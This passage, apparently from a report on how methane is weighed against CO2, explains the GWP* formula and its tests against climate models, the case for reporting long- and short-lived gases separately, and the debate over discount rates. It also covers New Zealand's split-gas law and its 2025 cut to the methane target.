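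In 2018 Allen and his co-authors spread this release over 20 years, at 140 tonnes a year, to stop the figures from jumping about with every change in emissions. After 20 years a steady source counted as zero. This was slightly too generous, because steady methane still adds some warming while the deep ocean catches up. Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, therefore based 75% of the result on the change in emissions and 25% on their current level. Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, then multiplied the whole result by 1.13. With a GWP100 of 28, their version is:

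CO2-warming-equivalent = 28 × (4.53 × this year's methane − 4.25 × methane 20 years ago)

Rearranging it shows where the numbers come from:

CO2-warming-equivalent = 28 × (4.25 × change over 20 years + 0.28 × this year's methane)

The 4.25 is approximately 1.13 × 0.75 × 100 ÷ 20, where 100 is the time horizon and 20 is the number of years over which the method spreads the CO2. The 0.28 is 1.13 × 0.25. Smith and his co-authors also write the formula with multiplied-out weights of 128 and 120, which differ slightly from 28 × 4.53 and 28 × 4.25 because of rounding.

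Cain and her co-authors got the 25% by fitting the formula to a simple climate model called FaIR. They used the model to calculate the warming in three standard scenarios for methane between 1900 and 2100, then looked for the split that best reproduced that warming. The best shares for the current level of emissions were 32%, 20% and 23%, which average 25%.

They checked the result with a separate calculation. In the climate model FaIR, if CO2 doubles over 70 years and then stays constant, the surface warms by 1.6°C by the time CO2 has doubled and by 2.75°C eventually. The remaining 1.15°C arrives with a time constant of 239 years, so in the decades after the doubling, warming grows by about 1.15 ÷ (239 × 1.6), or 0.3% a year. To cancel that growth, methane emissions would have to fall by 0.3% a year, the same rate at which the 2019 formula gives zero.

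Smith and his co-authors thought it unsatisfactory to rely on temperature at all, since a GWP needs only forcing. They asked how much CO2 someone would have to emit to reproduce the forcing from a given path of methane emissions, and used this approximation:

α × CO2 emissions = dF/dt + ρ × F

F is the forcing, dF/dt is how fast it is rising, and α is the forcing that a tonne of CO2 adds. The last term is there because forcing from CO2 fades by a fraction ρ, about 0.33% a year, once emissions stop. Rapidly rising methane therefore corresponds to a lot of CO2. Steady methane corresponds only to the small amount needed to replace the forcing that fades. Solving the equation gives the 2019 formula multiplied by a factor g, which depends only on s, the 25% share:

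g = (1 − e^(−s/(1 − s))) ÷ s = 1.13

The same derivation explains why 20 years works as the period of comparison. It is a little under twice methane's lifetime, and a new source reaches about 82% of its eventual forcing in that time. Allen and his co-authors originally chose 20 years because it was the longest period for which governments usually set emissions policies.

The revisions changed the treatment of a new source that emits one tonne of methane a year:

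| Method | CO2-equivalent per year, years 1 to 20 | CO2-equivalent per year, years 21 to 100 | Total over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP100 | 28 | 28 | 2,800 |
| GWP*, 2018 | 140 | 0 | 2,800 |
| GWP*, 2019 | 112 | 7 | 2,800 |
| GWP*, 2021 | 127 | 8 | about 3,160 |

GWP* also makes the choice of time horizon less important. Lengthening the horizon from 100 to 500 years cuts methane's GWP from 28 to 8, but GWP* multiplies the GWP by the horizon, so the equivalent one-off release of CO2 only rises from about 2,800 to 4,000 tonnes. The horizon must still be much longer than methane's lifetime, so 20 years is too short.

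### What the formula gives for different sources

The next table compares four methane sources. Three emitted one tonne a year 20 years ago, and the fourth did not yet exist.

| Source | Methane this year, in tonnes | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent, GWP100 | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent, GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.00 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Down 6% over 20 years | 0.94 | 26 | 0.2 |
| Down 10% over 20 years | 0.90 | 25 | −4.8 |
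| New | 1.00 | 28 | 127 |

For the steady source, the calculation is 28 × (4.53 − 4.25), or 7.8. For the source that has shrunk by 10%, it is 28 × (4.53 × 0.90 − 4.25), or −4.8. The minus sign means the source is causing less warming than before, as if someone were taking CO2 out of the air. If emissions grow by about 1% a year, GWP* and GWP100 give nearly the same figure.

Under the formula, a tonne of methane counts as 127 tonnes of CO2 in the year of its release, then takes 119 tonnes off the total 20 years later. *Are single global warming potential impact assessments adequate for carbon footprints* explains the larger number as methane's high initial impact and the smaller one as the part of that impact that reverses when the gas breaks down. A steady source gets a low figure because the subtraction for each tonne released 20 years earlier nearly cancels the addition for each new one.

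Cain and colleagues warned in 2019 against taking the figure of 8 to mean that methane matters only about a quarter as much as GWP100 implies, because most policies change emissions by enough for the larger term in the formula to dominate. Suppose a farmer had to pay a constant carbon price on GWP* emissions and discounted future costs at 3% a year. An extra tonne of methane would cost as much as 127 tonnes of CO2 now and save the cost of 119 tonnes in 20 years, a saving worth about 66 tonnes today. The net cost would equal that of 61 tonnes of CO2, more than twice methane's weight under GWP100.

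How fast methane emissions must fall to stop adding warming is less certain than the table suggests. When Cain and her co-authors varied the ocean's response time and the climate's sensitivity, the required fall ranged from 0.06% to 0.55% a year, or from about 1% to 10% over 20 years. In 2021, Cain and colleagues estimated it at around 0.5% a year. The formula counts a source that has shrunk by 10% as negative, but the warming from that source might only be holding steady.

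The required fall in methane emissions also depends on how quickly they rose in the past. If they had risen gradually over many centuries, the oceans would have had time to adjust, and constant emissions would cause almost no further warming. The coefficients reflect the rapid rise in global emissions since 1900, so they are less accurate for a single source with a different history.

### Tests against climate models

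Several of the GWP* papers put warming from CO2 at about 0.4°C per trillion tonnes emitted. If a method converts methane emissions to CO2-equivalents correctly, the running total of those equivalents should therefore rise and fall with the temperature. Most of the tests compare this total with the temperature.

Lynch and colleagues used the climate model FaIR to simulate a new source of 4 million tonnes of methane a year, which had warmed the planet by 0.0053°C after 75 years. They used the 2019 GWP* formula and a GWP100 of 32. With those values, the source's cumulative emissions over the 75 years equal 12 billion tonnes of CO2 under GWP*, which implies 0.0048°C of warming, and 9.6 billion tonnes under GWP100, which implies 0.0038°C. The two totals are equal by year 100, and after that GWP100 increasingly overstates the warming. When emissions instead fell to zero, the GWP* total fell with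 the temperature, while the GWP100 total kept rising until the emissions ended.

Lynch and his co-authors also tested whether the order of cuts matters. They started with steady emissions of both gases, in amounts that GWP100 treats as equal. One run stopped methane emissions after 50 years and CO2 emissions after 100, and the other reversed the order. GWP100 gives both runs the same final total. In the model, stopping methane first brought a large early drop in temperature, but stopping CO2 first left the planet cooler in the long run. The GWP* totals showed both effects.

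GWP* did not do better in every run. When methane emissions rose in a straight line, the modelled temperature over 50 years lay between the paths implied by the two methods.

The three scenarios from the 2019 paper cover a wider range of futures. Wherever methane emissions levelled off or fell, the GWP100 total stopped tracking the temperature. The 2018 version of GWP* exaggerated the cooling, and the 2019 version followed the temperature closely, partly because Cain and her co-authors had fitted the 25% share to the same scenarios. The factor of 1.13 later improved the match in the scenario with the strongest cuts and worsened it in the other two. Smith and colleagues concluded that the earlier match in those two was a coincidence, because methane adds less warming per tonne when emissions are high. They also accepted that a correction of around 10% might not be worth the extra complexity.

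Cain and her co-authors ran a more independent test in 2021, using 22 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C and that they had not used to set the coefficients, although they again used a version of FaIR. In the median scenario, warming from methane falls from 0.41°C in 2020 to 0.33°C in 2046 and 0.26°C in 2100. The running totals under GWP100 and GWP20 climb throughout, as if methane were adding more and more warming, while the GWP* total falls along with the modelled temperature.

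The IPCC made a similar comparison with a different simple model and two scenarios starting in 1750, one with strong emissions cuts and one with much weaker cuts. According to Collins and Frame, GWP100 and GWP* both tracked the warming while methane emissions were rising, as they did for most of the twentieth century. Once emissions fell, as climate agreements are meant to ensure, only GWP* and a related method called the combined GTP still tracked it.

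Allen and colleagues tested the 2018 version on regions. They estimated how much each region had warmed the planet by 2012 by running a simple model with that region's emissions alone, then checked how well different emissions totals predicted that warming. Annual emissions under GWP100 gave a typical error of more than 36%. Adding up each region's GWP100 emissions over its whole history reduced the error to just over 9%, and using GWP* for that sum reduced it to 2%. Most of the improvement came from counting past emissions, which is possible with GWP100 too.

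All of these tests used simple climate models. In 2019 Cain and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically used complex models to find out how fast methane emissions must fall to stop adding warming. GWP* also has the uncertainty of methane's GWP100, about 40%, because it multiplies everything by GWP100. It is better supported as a guide to whether methane's warming is growing or shrinking than as a measure of the exact amount of warming.

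### The IPCC's assessment

In its 2021 report, the IPCC called GWP* and the combined GTP "well suited" to estimating how emissions of several gases over time affect temperature. It had high confidence that they do this better than standard GWPs or GTPs. It added that governments could instead get the same improvement by treating short-lived and long-lived gases separately.

The IPCC also found that the choice of method changes what "net zero" means. If the world reaches net-zero greenhouse gas emissions under GWP100, the temperature typically peaks and then declines, because countries have to remove CO2 to offset methane that is adding little new warming. Net zero under GWP* leads to a roughly stable temperature. Governments that wanted cooling could still set a GWP* target below zero. Collins and Frame calculate that emissions of −5.5 billion tonnes a year would lower the temperature by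 about 0.25°C per century.

Even so, the IPCC recommended neither new method. It noted that people had raised concerns about the methods' fairness, but left these out of its physical assessment. Collins and Frame write that fairness depends on "how metrics are used", not on the metrics themselves.

### What its designers say it is for

The scientists who developed GWP* present it mainly as a way to track warming. In 2021 Cain and her co-authors described it as a simpler alternative to a climate model, which governments could use to check whether their national plans would together meet the Paris temperature goal. It needs only figures that countries already report, provided they list methane separately from CO2 and nitrous oxide. It could also show which of two plans for a sector such as farming would lead to less warming.

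Allen and his co-authors gave an example in 2018. If countries kept their Paris pledges, their combined emissions of CO2, methane and nitrous oxide in 2030 would be 18% lower than without any climate policy as measured by GWP100, and 28% lower as measured by GWP*. Only the 28% translates directly into an effect on temperature, because these gases would be warming the planet 28% more slowly in that year.

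The same papers do not settle who should cut emissions. Cain and her co-authors wrote in 2021 that they were not advocating any particular net-zero target, and that governments would have to settle historical responsibility and fair shares whichever method they used. They acknowledged the objection that a formula based on changes in emissions could reward those who already emit a lot, which is also an issue in New Zealand's dispute over its methane target. Lynch and his co-authors were less neutral, arguing that GWP100 itself could be unfair because it might require long-standing methane emitters to undo past warming while CO2 emitters only had to stop adding more.

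The Öko-Institut sees a practical problem with using GWP* to plan cuts, since a country can have a negative total and still emit a lot. If a country emitted 4 million tonnes of methane a year and cut this by 10% over 20 years, its GWP* total would be −19 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. It would still emit 3.6 million tonnes of methane a year, or about 100 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent under GWP100. Allen and his co-authors made a similar point about steady emissions, which counted as zero in their version, although cutting them could still be an important way to reduce warming.

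## The case for separate targets, and New Zealand's experience

A government that sets one target for long-lived gases and another for methane does not have to decide how many tonnes of CO2 a tonne of methane is worth. Supporters of these split-gas targets also argue that the two need different treatment because CO2 emissions must reach net zero to stop adding warming, while methane emissions need not. New Zealand has had a split-gas target in law since 2019. In December 2025 it roughly halved the methane cut required by 2050, without changing any weight.

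### What researchers from rival camps agreed on

*Indicate separate contributions of long-lived and short-lived greenhouse gases* (Allen, Peters and colleagues, 2022) was a joint proposal by members of two groups, the designers of GWP* and their critics, who had been arguing in journals for about three years. Its 33 authors included Myles Allen and Michelle Cain, who had developed GWP*; Joeri Rogelj and Carl Schleussner, who had warned that applying it to individual countries could be unfair; Keith Shine; and Steven Hamburg of the Environmental Defense Fund.

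Countries already list each gas separately when they report past emissions under the Paris Agreement, but they almost always state future targets as a single total in CO2-equivalent. The signatories asked governments and companies to say how much of that total would come from gases that last about a century or longer, such as CO2 and nitrous oxide, and how much from short-lived gases such as methane. They did not ask anyone to stop using the total or GWP100.

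They wanted the extra figures because nobody can work out the effect on temperature from the total alone. With the approximate values in the statement, warming over several decades is:

Warming ≈ k × (L × t + 90 × change in S + 0.25 × S × t)

L and S are the average yearly emissions of long-lived and short-lived gases, in tonnes of CO2-equivalent under GWP100. t is the number of years, and k is the warming from one tonne of CO2. As in GWP*, short-lived emissions matter mainly when their rate changes.

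Suppose a country has emitted 100 million tonnes of CO2 and 100 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in methane every year for decades. It now cuts its total by a quarter. The figures below are in millions of tonnes, and the last column gives the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over the next 30 years.

| | CO2 per year | Methane per year | Total per year | Warming over 30 years, as CO2 |
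|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 100 | 100 | 200 | 3,750 |
| Cuts only CO2 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 2,250 |
| Cuts only methane | 100 | 50 | 150 | −1,125 |

Both cuts meet the same target, but one slows the warming and the other reverses it for a time. After a century the two are much closer, at 7,500 and 6,750, as one would expect from a 100-year weight.

The signatories said they still disagreed about how to set fair targets for individual emitters, how to use the additional figures, and how to interpret the Paris Agreement. They also accepted that governments might go on trading cuts in one group of gases for cuts in the other. The statement therefore supports separate figures, a weaker demand than separate binding targets.

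Critics of GWP* could sign it because anyone with the two figures can calculate a total by whichever method they prefer. Someone who wants a 20-year total, for example, can get close by tripling the short-lived figure. Separate figures also prevent a country from using a negative total to hide large methane emissions.

Governments would still need weights within each group, but those are much less controversial, because they depend far less on the time horizon. A tonne of the refrigerant HFC-32, for example, counts as about 34 tonnes of methane over 20 years and 29 over 100.

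### How much methane would have to fall

A government that sets separate targets for greenhouse gases must decide how much to cut methane. In *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C*, Weber, Knutti and Brunner (2026) start from a limit on peak warming and calculate the smallest methane cut that would keep the world within it.

Existing scenarios don't help much with this because CO2 and methane emissions tend to fall together in them. This is partly because some activities, such as producing fossil fuels, release both gases, and partly because the economic models behind the scenarios usually convert methane to CO2 equivalents with GWP100 before calculating the cheapest cuts. Weber and his co-authors instead treated the two gases as independent. They combined many straight-line emissions paths for each gas, starting in 2025, added compatible paths for other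 gases and airborne particles, and ran the combinations through the climate model FaIR.

A companion article, *Limiting warming by carbon dioxide and methane mitigation*, gives the results in more detail. The table shows how much global methane emissions can change between 2020 and the year CO2 emissions reach net zero, for an even chance of staying within each warming limit.

| Peak warming | Net-zero CO2 in 2050 | Net-zero CO2 in 2060 | Net-zero CO2 in 2070 |
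|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7°C | −69% | No methane cut is enough | No methane cut is enough |
| 1.8°C | −32% | −56% | −81% |
| 1.9°C | −10% | −28% | −49% |
| 2.0°C | +8% | −8% | −25% |

If the 2050 net-zero target covers all greenhouse gases instead of only CO2, the methane cut needed to limit warming to 1.7°C falls from 69% to 63%. Under current policies, methane emissions are on course to rise about 20% by 2050. That would take peak warming above 2°C even if CO2 emissions reached net zero in the same year.

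The study also tests the aim of "no additional warming", which means cutting methane only enough to hold the warming it causes at the level of a chosen year. Scientists estimate that people can emit another 1,000 to 1,150 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2025 and still have an even chance of staying below 2°C. According to Weber and colleagues, this CO2 budget assumes that methane emissions fall by 27 to 35% by 2050. If the world aimed only for no additional warming from methane, the budget would shrink by around 30%, to about 750 billion tonnes. With no methane cuts, the budget for 1.7°C would already be used up.

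Real emissions will not follow straight lines, and an even chance of meeting a limit is a modest standard. The calculation is also global, so it doesn't show how much of a 69% cut should come from New Zealand's cows and how much from Texan gas wells.

### New Zealand's 2019 law

New Zealand had reason to take an early interest in the question. Biogenic methane makes up about 48% of its gross emissions under GWP100, and about nine-tenths of that methane comes from livestock. To reach net zero for all gases combined, the country would have to remove CO2 every year to offset the methane from its remaining herds.

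The 2019 law set two targets. Emissions of all greenhouse gases except biogenic methane must reach net zero by 2050, after counting removals such as new forests. Biogenic methane must fall to 10% below its 2017 level by 2030, and to 24% to 47% below that level by 2050.

The law divides the gases partly by source, not strictly by lifetime. It requires net zero for CO2 and for methane from leaking gas pipes, but not for methane from cows, even though the extra carbon in fossil methane raises its 100-year weight by only about 10%.

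The range of 24 to 47% came from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, as Shadbolt, Frame and colleagues (2024) explain in *Methane science and target review*. It covers the middle half of the cuts in farm methane between 2010 and 2050 in scenarios that limit warming to about 1.5°C. The IPCC presented these figures as global illustrations, not as requirements for any country. The models behind such scenarios commonly use GWP100 to find the cheapest cuts, so the 100-year weight probably influenced the law's methane target, even though the law was designed to avoid that weight.

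### Two reviews that asked different questions

The law created an independent Climate Change Commission, which must review the 2050 target every five years. In November 2024 the Commission advised the government to tighten both parts of the target. It recommended cutting methane by 35 to 47% and bringing net emissions of the other gases, including those from international shipping and aviation, to at least 20 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent below zero. It judged that scientists' understanding of climate impacts, action by other countries, and the burden on future generations had all changed significantly since 2019.

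By then the government had ordered a review of its own. The National Party and its coalition partner ACT had agreed to keep the split-gas approach, but to check whether the methane target was consistent with "no additional warming". The Ministry for the Environment's *Methane Science and Target Review Terms of Reference* (2024) asked a panel of scientists what cut would hold the warming from New Zealand's biogenic methane at its 2017 level. It said that choosing an appropriate target was "a judgement for the Government", and that the panel was not to judge how different sectors or countries should share the burden.

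Ministers had picked 2017 themselves. The Ministry for the Environment's briefing *Finalising the Terms of Reference for the Methane Science and Target Review* records that ministers preferred that year because the existing target already used it. Officials pointed out that the year served a different purpose in the existing target. The 2019 law uses 2017 only as the starting point for measuring a percentage cut, whereas in a no-additional-warming target the year determines how much warming the country may keep causing. Carbon News reported that holding warming to its 1990 level would require a 53% cut.

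The officials also asked ministers to make the panel consider a world that meets the 1.5°C goal. They warned that the panel might otherwise base its target on a scenario that overshoots 1.5°C. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ, the campaign group behind *Methane Matters*, still called the terms "unduly narrow".

The panel of five included David Frame and William Collins, who had both signed the 2022 statement, and Myles Allen was one of its peer reviewers. The panel ran FaIR with and without New Zealand's biogenic methane and took the difference as the warming that the methane causes. It then looked for the smallest steady cut that would bring this warming back to its 2017 level by 2050. The answer depended on what the rest of the world did:

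| What the rest of the world does | Cut needed by 2050, from 2017 |
|---|---|
| Cuts emissions fast enough for 1.5°C | 24% |
| Cuts emissions fast enough to stay below 2°C | 14% |
| Follows a middle path, close to the recent trend | 15% |
| Lets emissions keep growing | 1% |

New Zealand's emissions in 2022 were already 1% below 2017, so in the last case it would not need to cut them further. New Zealand has to cut less when other countries cut less because methane absorbs heat only at certain wavelengths. When the air already contains a lot of methane, there is less heat left at those wavelengths for an extra tonne to trap.

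The physics is sound, but this makes for an odd climate target. A country would relax its efforts just as everyone else failed, even though the world would be hotter and each further bit of warming would probably do more damage. Shadbolt and colleagues acknowledge that the result seems counterintuitive, and explain that they calculated only New Zealand's contribution to warming, not total warming.

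Their numbers are fairly robust. Raising or lowering New Zealand's entire emissions record by 16% did not change which scenarios passed the test. An earlier study, paid for by farming groups, found that cuts of 8 to 27% from 2020 levels would be enough, and a 2018 study found 10 to 22% from 2016 levels. The scientists nearly agreed on the cuts needed for no additional warming, but the panel's terms of reference kept it from considering whether the country should aim for that.

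### The change of 2025

In October 2025 the government said it would lower the 2050 methane target to a cut of 14 to 24%, matching the panel's main scenarios. According to the Ministry for the Environment's *Government resets 2050 biogenic methane target* (2025), the 10% target for 2030 and the net-zero target for other gases would stay, and another methane review would take place in 2040. Ministers also ruled out a tax on farm methane and pointed to more than $400 million of government money for methane-cutting technology. Parliament changed the law in December.

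The government explained why it rejected the Commission's advice in the Ministry for the Environment's *Government Response to the Climate Change Commission Report* (2025). It estimated that the Commission's targets would make the economy 2.2% smaller in 2050 than under existing policy, and farm output 17% smaller. They would also reduce the warming New Zealand causes by 3.1 to 4.9% in 2050 and by 20 to 27% in 2100.

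These figures do not show how much a 35% methane cut would cost by itself. The document gives 2.2% as the cost of the Commission's whole package, but elsewhere as the cost of taking the other gases 20 million tonnes below zero. The ministry also expected policies already in its plan to cut methane by around 25% by 2050, so the new target requires no further policies.

Farmers welcomed the change. In 1News' *Govt to lower methane reduction target, rules out methane taxes*, Wayne Langford, president of the lobby group Federated Farmers, called it "long overdue" and said earlier policies would have closed farms and sent production overseas. ACT's leader, David Seymour, said the new target reflected science, not ideology. The Green Party's co-leader, Chlöe Swarbrick, called the principle of "no additional warming" a "cheap accounting trick".

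Scientists also disagreed about the change in their comments in Science Media Centre's *NZ's new targets to manage its methane emissions*. James Renwick, a climate scientist and former member of the Commission, thought it was lenient on farmers and went against the Paris Agreement's call for countries' "highest possible ambition". Frame defended it, arguing that the 2019 law was based on an expectation of rapid global progress towards 1.5°C, but that global farm methane emissions had instead risen by 4.1% since 2015. He suggested that countries that get too far ahead of others risk a political reaction that could end their commitments. But he was disappointed that the government had ruled out a price on methane.

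Christina Hood, an independent policy analyst, estimated that the extra warming would roughly equal the effect of tripling all of New Zealand's other emissions until 2050. The formula in the 2022 statement gives a similar result for the most extreme comparison, between a 47% cut and a 14% cut. The difference of 12.6 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year has the same warming effect as about 1.1 billion tonnes of CO2. The country's other emissions, now roughly 41 million tonnes a year, would total about 500 million tonnes if they fell steadily to zero by 2050, so tripling them would add another billion. Comparing the lower ends of the two ranges, 24% and 14%, gives about a third as much extra warming.

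Hood's argument relies on the same physics as the case for no additional warming. If a herd of constant size adds little new warming, a lasting cut in its emissions brings a lot of cooling, and forgoing the cut means losing that cooling.

Luke Harrington of the University of Waikato took a position between the two sides. He said that cuts of 10 to 25% would stabilise the warming from the country's biogenic methane, and that deeper cuts would reverse some of it. He considered the choice between those aims a value judgement, and himself favoured a cut of 25 to 35%. He also said that if governments adjust methane targets to fit a temperature outcome, they should, by the same reasoning, bring forward the date for net-zero CO2.

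### After the 2026 election

The target of 14 to 24% still stands after the November 2026 general election. Neither the governing coalition nor the opposition won a majority, and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon stayed on as caretaker, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). His National Party, ACT and New Zealand First need the support of Opportunity, a centrist party new to parliament. They were still negotiating on 1 December, according to Chapman's *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* (2026).

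The Opportunity Party had campaigned on the Commission's methane target of 35 to 47%. Federated Farmers (2026) attacked the target as unscientific and unaffordable, while Greenpeace welcomed it in *Opportunity climate policy a step in the right direction* (2026). But the party has not made the target a condition of its support. In *Our Bottom Lines for 2026* (2026), it demands only that New Zealand recommit to its Paris obligations and protect the Commission's role. The party's leader, Qiulae Wong, has since said that this is largely about preserving the status quo (NEWS WIRE, *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom*, 2026).

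The other parties are pushing in the opposite direction. ACT wants to abolish the Commission and repeal the net-zero target for long-lived gases, and New Zealand First wants to leave the Paris Agreement. These talks therefore look unlikely to restore the 2019 methane range.

ACT would also extend the split-gas approach to the country's international pledge, which is still a single total. Its agriculture spokesman, Andrew Hoggard, said before the election that the party would support staying in the Paris Agreement on that condition. He pointed to Uruguay, which already reports separate reductions.

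### The farm organisations' call

Farming groups elsewhere have taken up the idea. In July 2026, 42 organisations from 17 countries called on governments to report farm methane separately from CO2, according to FarmingUK's *Farm groups call for overhaul of livestock emissions accounting* (2026). They accepted GWP100 for comparing long-lived gases but said using it for methane "creates ambiguity by obscuring the warming impacts of the different gases". Britain's National Farmers' Union, which supports the call, expects separate figures to help farmers see which measures work and get more credit for their progress.

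The farm groups' request is close to what the 33 researchers had proposed four years earlier, but the groups also said how far each gas should fall. Long-lived gases must reach net zero, they argued, while short-lived gases "only need to decline gradually to have the same effect". That is true if "the same effect" means adding no further warming. The researchers had deliberately left open whether this was enough for methane. Weber and his colleagues, who also want separate targets, found that aiming only for this with methane would use up nearly a third of the remaining CO2 budget for 2°C.

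Greenpeace criticizes the farm groups but does not want the gases kept apart. It calls the idea of "no additional warming" unscientific, and would bring New Zealand's farms into the existing emissions trading scheme to pay for their emissions alongside other polluters. Frame called putting farm methane into that scheme a "discredited idea" and would have preferred a separate price.

### The exchange rate returns in the targets

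Two separate targets contain no exchange rate, but whoever sets them still has to trade one gas against the other. Weber and colleagues find that a world that reaches net-zero CO2 in 2060 instead of 2050 can still stay within 1.8°C if it cuts methane by 56% instead of 32%. Cutting methane only enough for no additional warming shrinks the CO2 budget for 2°C by 250 to 400 billion tonnes. That is six to ten years of emissions from fossil fuels and industry at the 2023 rate Shadbolt and colleagues give, 39 billion tonnes a year.

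The table converts New Zealand's targets back into a single total for 2050, using the 100-year weight of 28 and the 2017 level of 1.361 million tonnes of biogenic methane. The last three columns are in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year.

| Target | Methane cut | Methane remaining | Other gases, net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 law | 24–47% | 20–29 | 0 | 20–29 |
| Commission's advice | 35–47% | 20–25 | −20 | 0–5 |
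| 2025 law | 14–24% | 29–33 | 0 | 29–33 |

At their strictest, the Commission's two targets add up to almost exactly net zero for all gases under GWP100. The Ministry for the Environment noted that this would match the targets of comparable countries. With a weight of 80, the same methane would count as 58 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the total would be 38 million tonnes above zero. Anyone who compares New Zealand's ambition with that of countries with a single target therefore still has to choose a weight.

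The government still converts methane to CO2-equivalent in its emissions budgets, which combine all the gases and cover periods of about five years on the way to 2050. The ministry warned that a weaker methane target could either shift more of the emissions cuts to industries in the trading scheme or force the government to change the budgets.

Separate targets make it easier to see what a government has decided. Under a single target, ministers in New Zealand could have loosened policy about as much by switching from GWP100 to GWP*, and few voters would have followed the argument. Because methane had its own target, they had to lower the legislated cut from 24–47% to 14–24% and defend the smaller numbers.

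Binding separate targets also give up the main advantage of a common unit. A country that could cut CO2 more cheaply than expected could not use the extra cuts to make up for a shortfall in methane, even if the climate would be no worse off. The 33 researchers avoided this problem by asking only for separate figures. Governments could still trade between the gases, and outsiders could check how the trades affect the temperature.

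## How much should warming in the next few decades count?

Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that methane warms the planet strongly for a few decades and that most of the warming then fades. They disagree about how much those decades should count compared with later ones. Anyone who picks a time horizon makes that judgement, often without stating it. For example, a 20-year horizon ignores everything a gas does after year 20. Economists express the same judgement as a discount rate, and some researchers have calculated which rate corresponds to which horizon.

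### From a time horizon to a discount rate

Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, started with a pulse of 28.3 million tonnes of methane, released in 2011, and an equal mass of CO2. For every year to 2500 they calculated the extra forcing, the extra warming and the extra damage, using this formula:

Damage = a × (warming)² × GDP

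Here a is a constant that cancels out when comparing the two gases. They discounted each year's damage to its present value, added up the years and divided methane's total by CO2's. With a 3% discount rate and their central assumptions, a tonne of methane did as much damage as 24.8 tonnes of CO2. The methane did more damage for the first 42 years, and the CO2 did more after that. They then looked for the horizon at which methane's GWP would equal the damage ratio.

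| Starting point | What it corresponds to | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| GWP100 | discount rate of 3.3% | 2.7 to 4.1% |
| GWP20 | discount rate of 12.6% | 11.1 to 14.6% |
| Discount rate of 3% | horizon of 118 years | 84 to 171 years |
| Discount rate of 7% | horizon of 38 years | 32 to 47 years |

The ranges come from 972 combinations of assumptions. Economic growth affected methane's weight most. At a 3% discount rate, moving from the slowest growth to the fastest roughly halved the weight, while varying the climate's sensitivity to forcing changed it by only about 16%. Sarofim and Giordano concluded that GWP20 implied a higher discount rate than any published climate analysis had used.

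The 3.3% figure assumes that the economy grows. The same warming does more damage in dollars when GDP is higher, so it takes a higher discount rate to offset that growth. When the two researchers held GDP constant, GWP100 corresponded to a rate of only 1.2%. Schmalensee's formula gives a similar answer. It depends only on the gap between the discount rate and the rate at which damage grows. A gap of about 1 percentage point produces a weight near 28, while a weight of 80 requires a gap of about 8 points.

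*A theoretical basis for the equivalence between physical and economic climate metrics* (Mallapragada and Mignone, 2019) used a different derivation and a more detailed climate model. It also matched GWP100 with a discount rate of about 3%, but matched GWP20 with "7% (or greater)". That range is compatible with the 12.6% estimate for GWP20, but makes it look less secure than the 3% estimate for GWP100. Under either estimate for GWP20, its discount rate is at least twice that of GWP100.

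These rates describe the effect of a GWP on methane's weight, but nobody uses them to calculate that weight. A GWP applies no discount before its horizon, as Tol (2012) and several co-authors point out, so a horizon that suits methane may not suit other gases. At a 3% discount rate, Sarofim and Giordano found that GWP100 gives methane 15% too much weight and the very long-lived PFC-14 38% too little. For nitrous oxide, no horizon gives a weight as high as the damage ratio.

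### A harm fifty years away

The gap between 3% and 12% is easier to judge in money. This is the present value of $1 million of damage:

| Years until the damage | At 3% | At 7% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $554,000 | $258,000 | $104,000 |
| 50 | $228,000 | $34,000 | $3,500 |
| 100 | $52,000 | $1,150 | $12 |

At a 3% discount rate, it would be worth spending up to $228,000 today to prevent the damage 50 years from now, but at 12% it would be worth spending less than $4,000.

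In March 2026, Zeke Hausfather used the 12% figure to argue against New York's 20-year weight in *Using a 20-year period for comparing methane to CO2*, published in The Climate Brink. He wrote that at this rate, an impact on someone alive 100 years from now is worth 2% as much as the same impact today. The value actually falls to 2% after 35 years and to about 0.001% after 100, so his mistake understates his case.

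The table understates how much weight a 3% rate gives future generations, because people in a richer world will have more dollars to lose. Sarofim and Giordano assumed that the economy grows by 2.5% a year. With that growth and a 3.3% discount rate, losing 1% of GDP 50 years from now counts 68% as much as losing 1% now. With a 12.6% discount rate, it counts less than 1% as much.

### Hausfather's model runs

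Hausfather also used the climate model FaIR to compare the temperature effects of cuts that the weights treat as equal. He simulated cutting emissions by one billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year for 20 years, first entirely as CO2 and then entirely as methane. That amount equals 33.6 million tonnes of methane a year under GWP100 and 12.1 million tonnes under GWP20. The CO2 cut cooled the planet by about 0.01°C, and that cooling lasted. The last two columns compare each option's cooling with that of the CO2 cut.

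| What is cut each year for 20 years | Cooling in 2050 | Cooling in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tonnes of CO2 | 1 | 1 |
| 33.6 million tonnes of methane (GWP100) | 3.6 | 0.40 |
| 12.1 million tonnes of methane (GWP20) | 1.3 | 0.15 |

Methane behaves the same way in both of the lower rows. The GWP20 row shows less cooling because the cut is 64% smaller.

Hausfather says that GWP20 gives "the worst of both worlds", with little extra cooling at first and much less later. By his numbers, a tonne of methane would have to count as about 12 tonnes of CO2 for methane and CO2 cuts to cool the planet equally in 2100. But for equal cooling in 2050, it would have to count as about 107, which is more than under GWP20, so someone who cared only about 2050 could fairly say that even GWP20 undervalues methane.

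In the runs, the cuts also stop after 20 years and methane emissions resume. Permanently closing a leaking gas field would keep the temperature down for longer. When Hausfather kept the cuts going, methane cuts avoided less warming than CO2 cuts after about 40 years if GWP20 was used to equate them, and after about 135 years if GWP100 was used.

### How a higher weight can lead to smaller cuts

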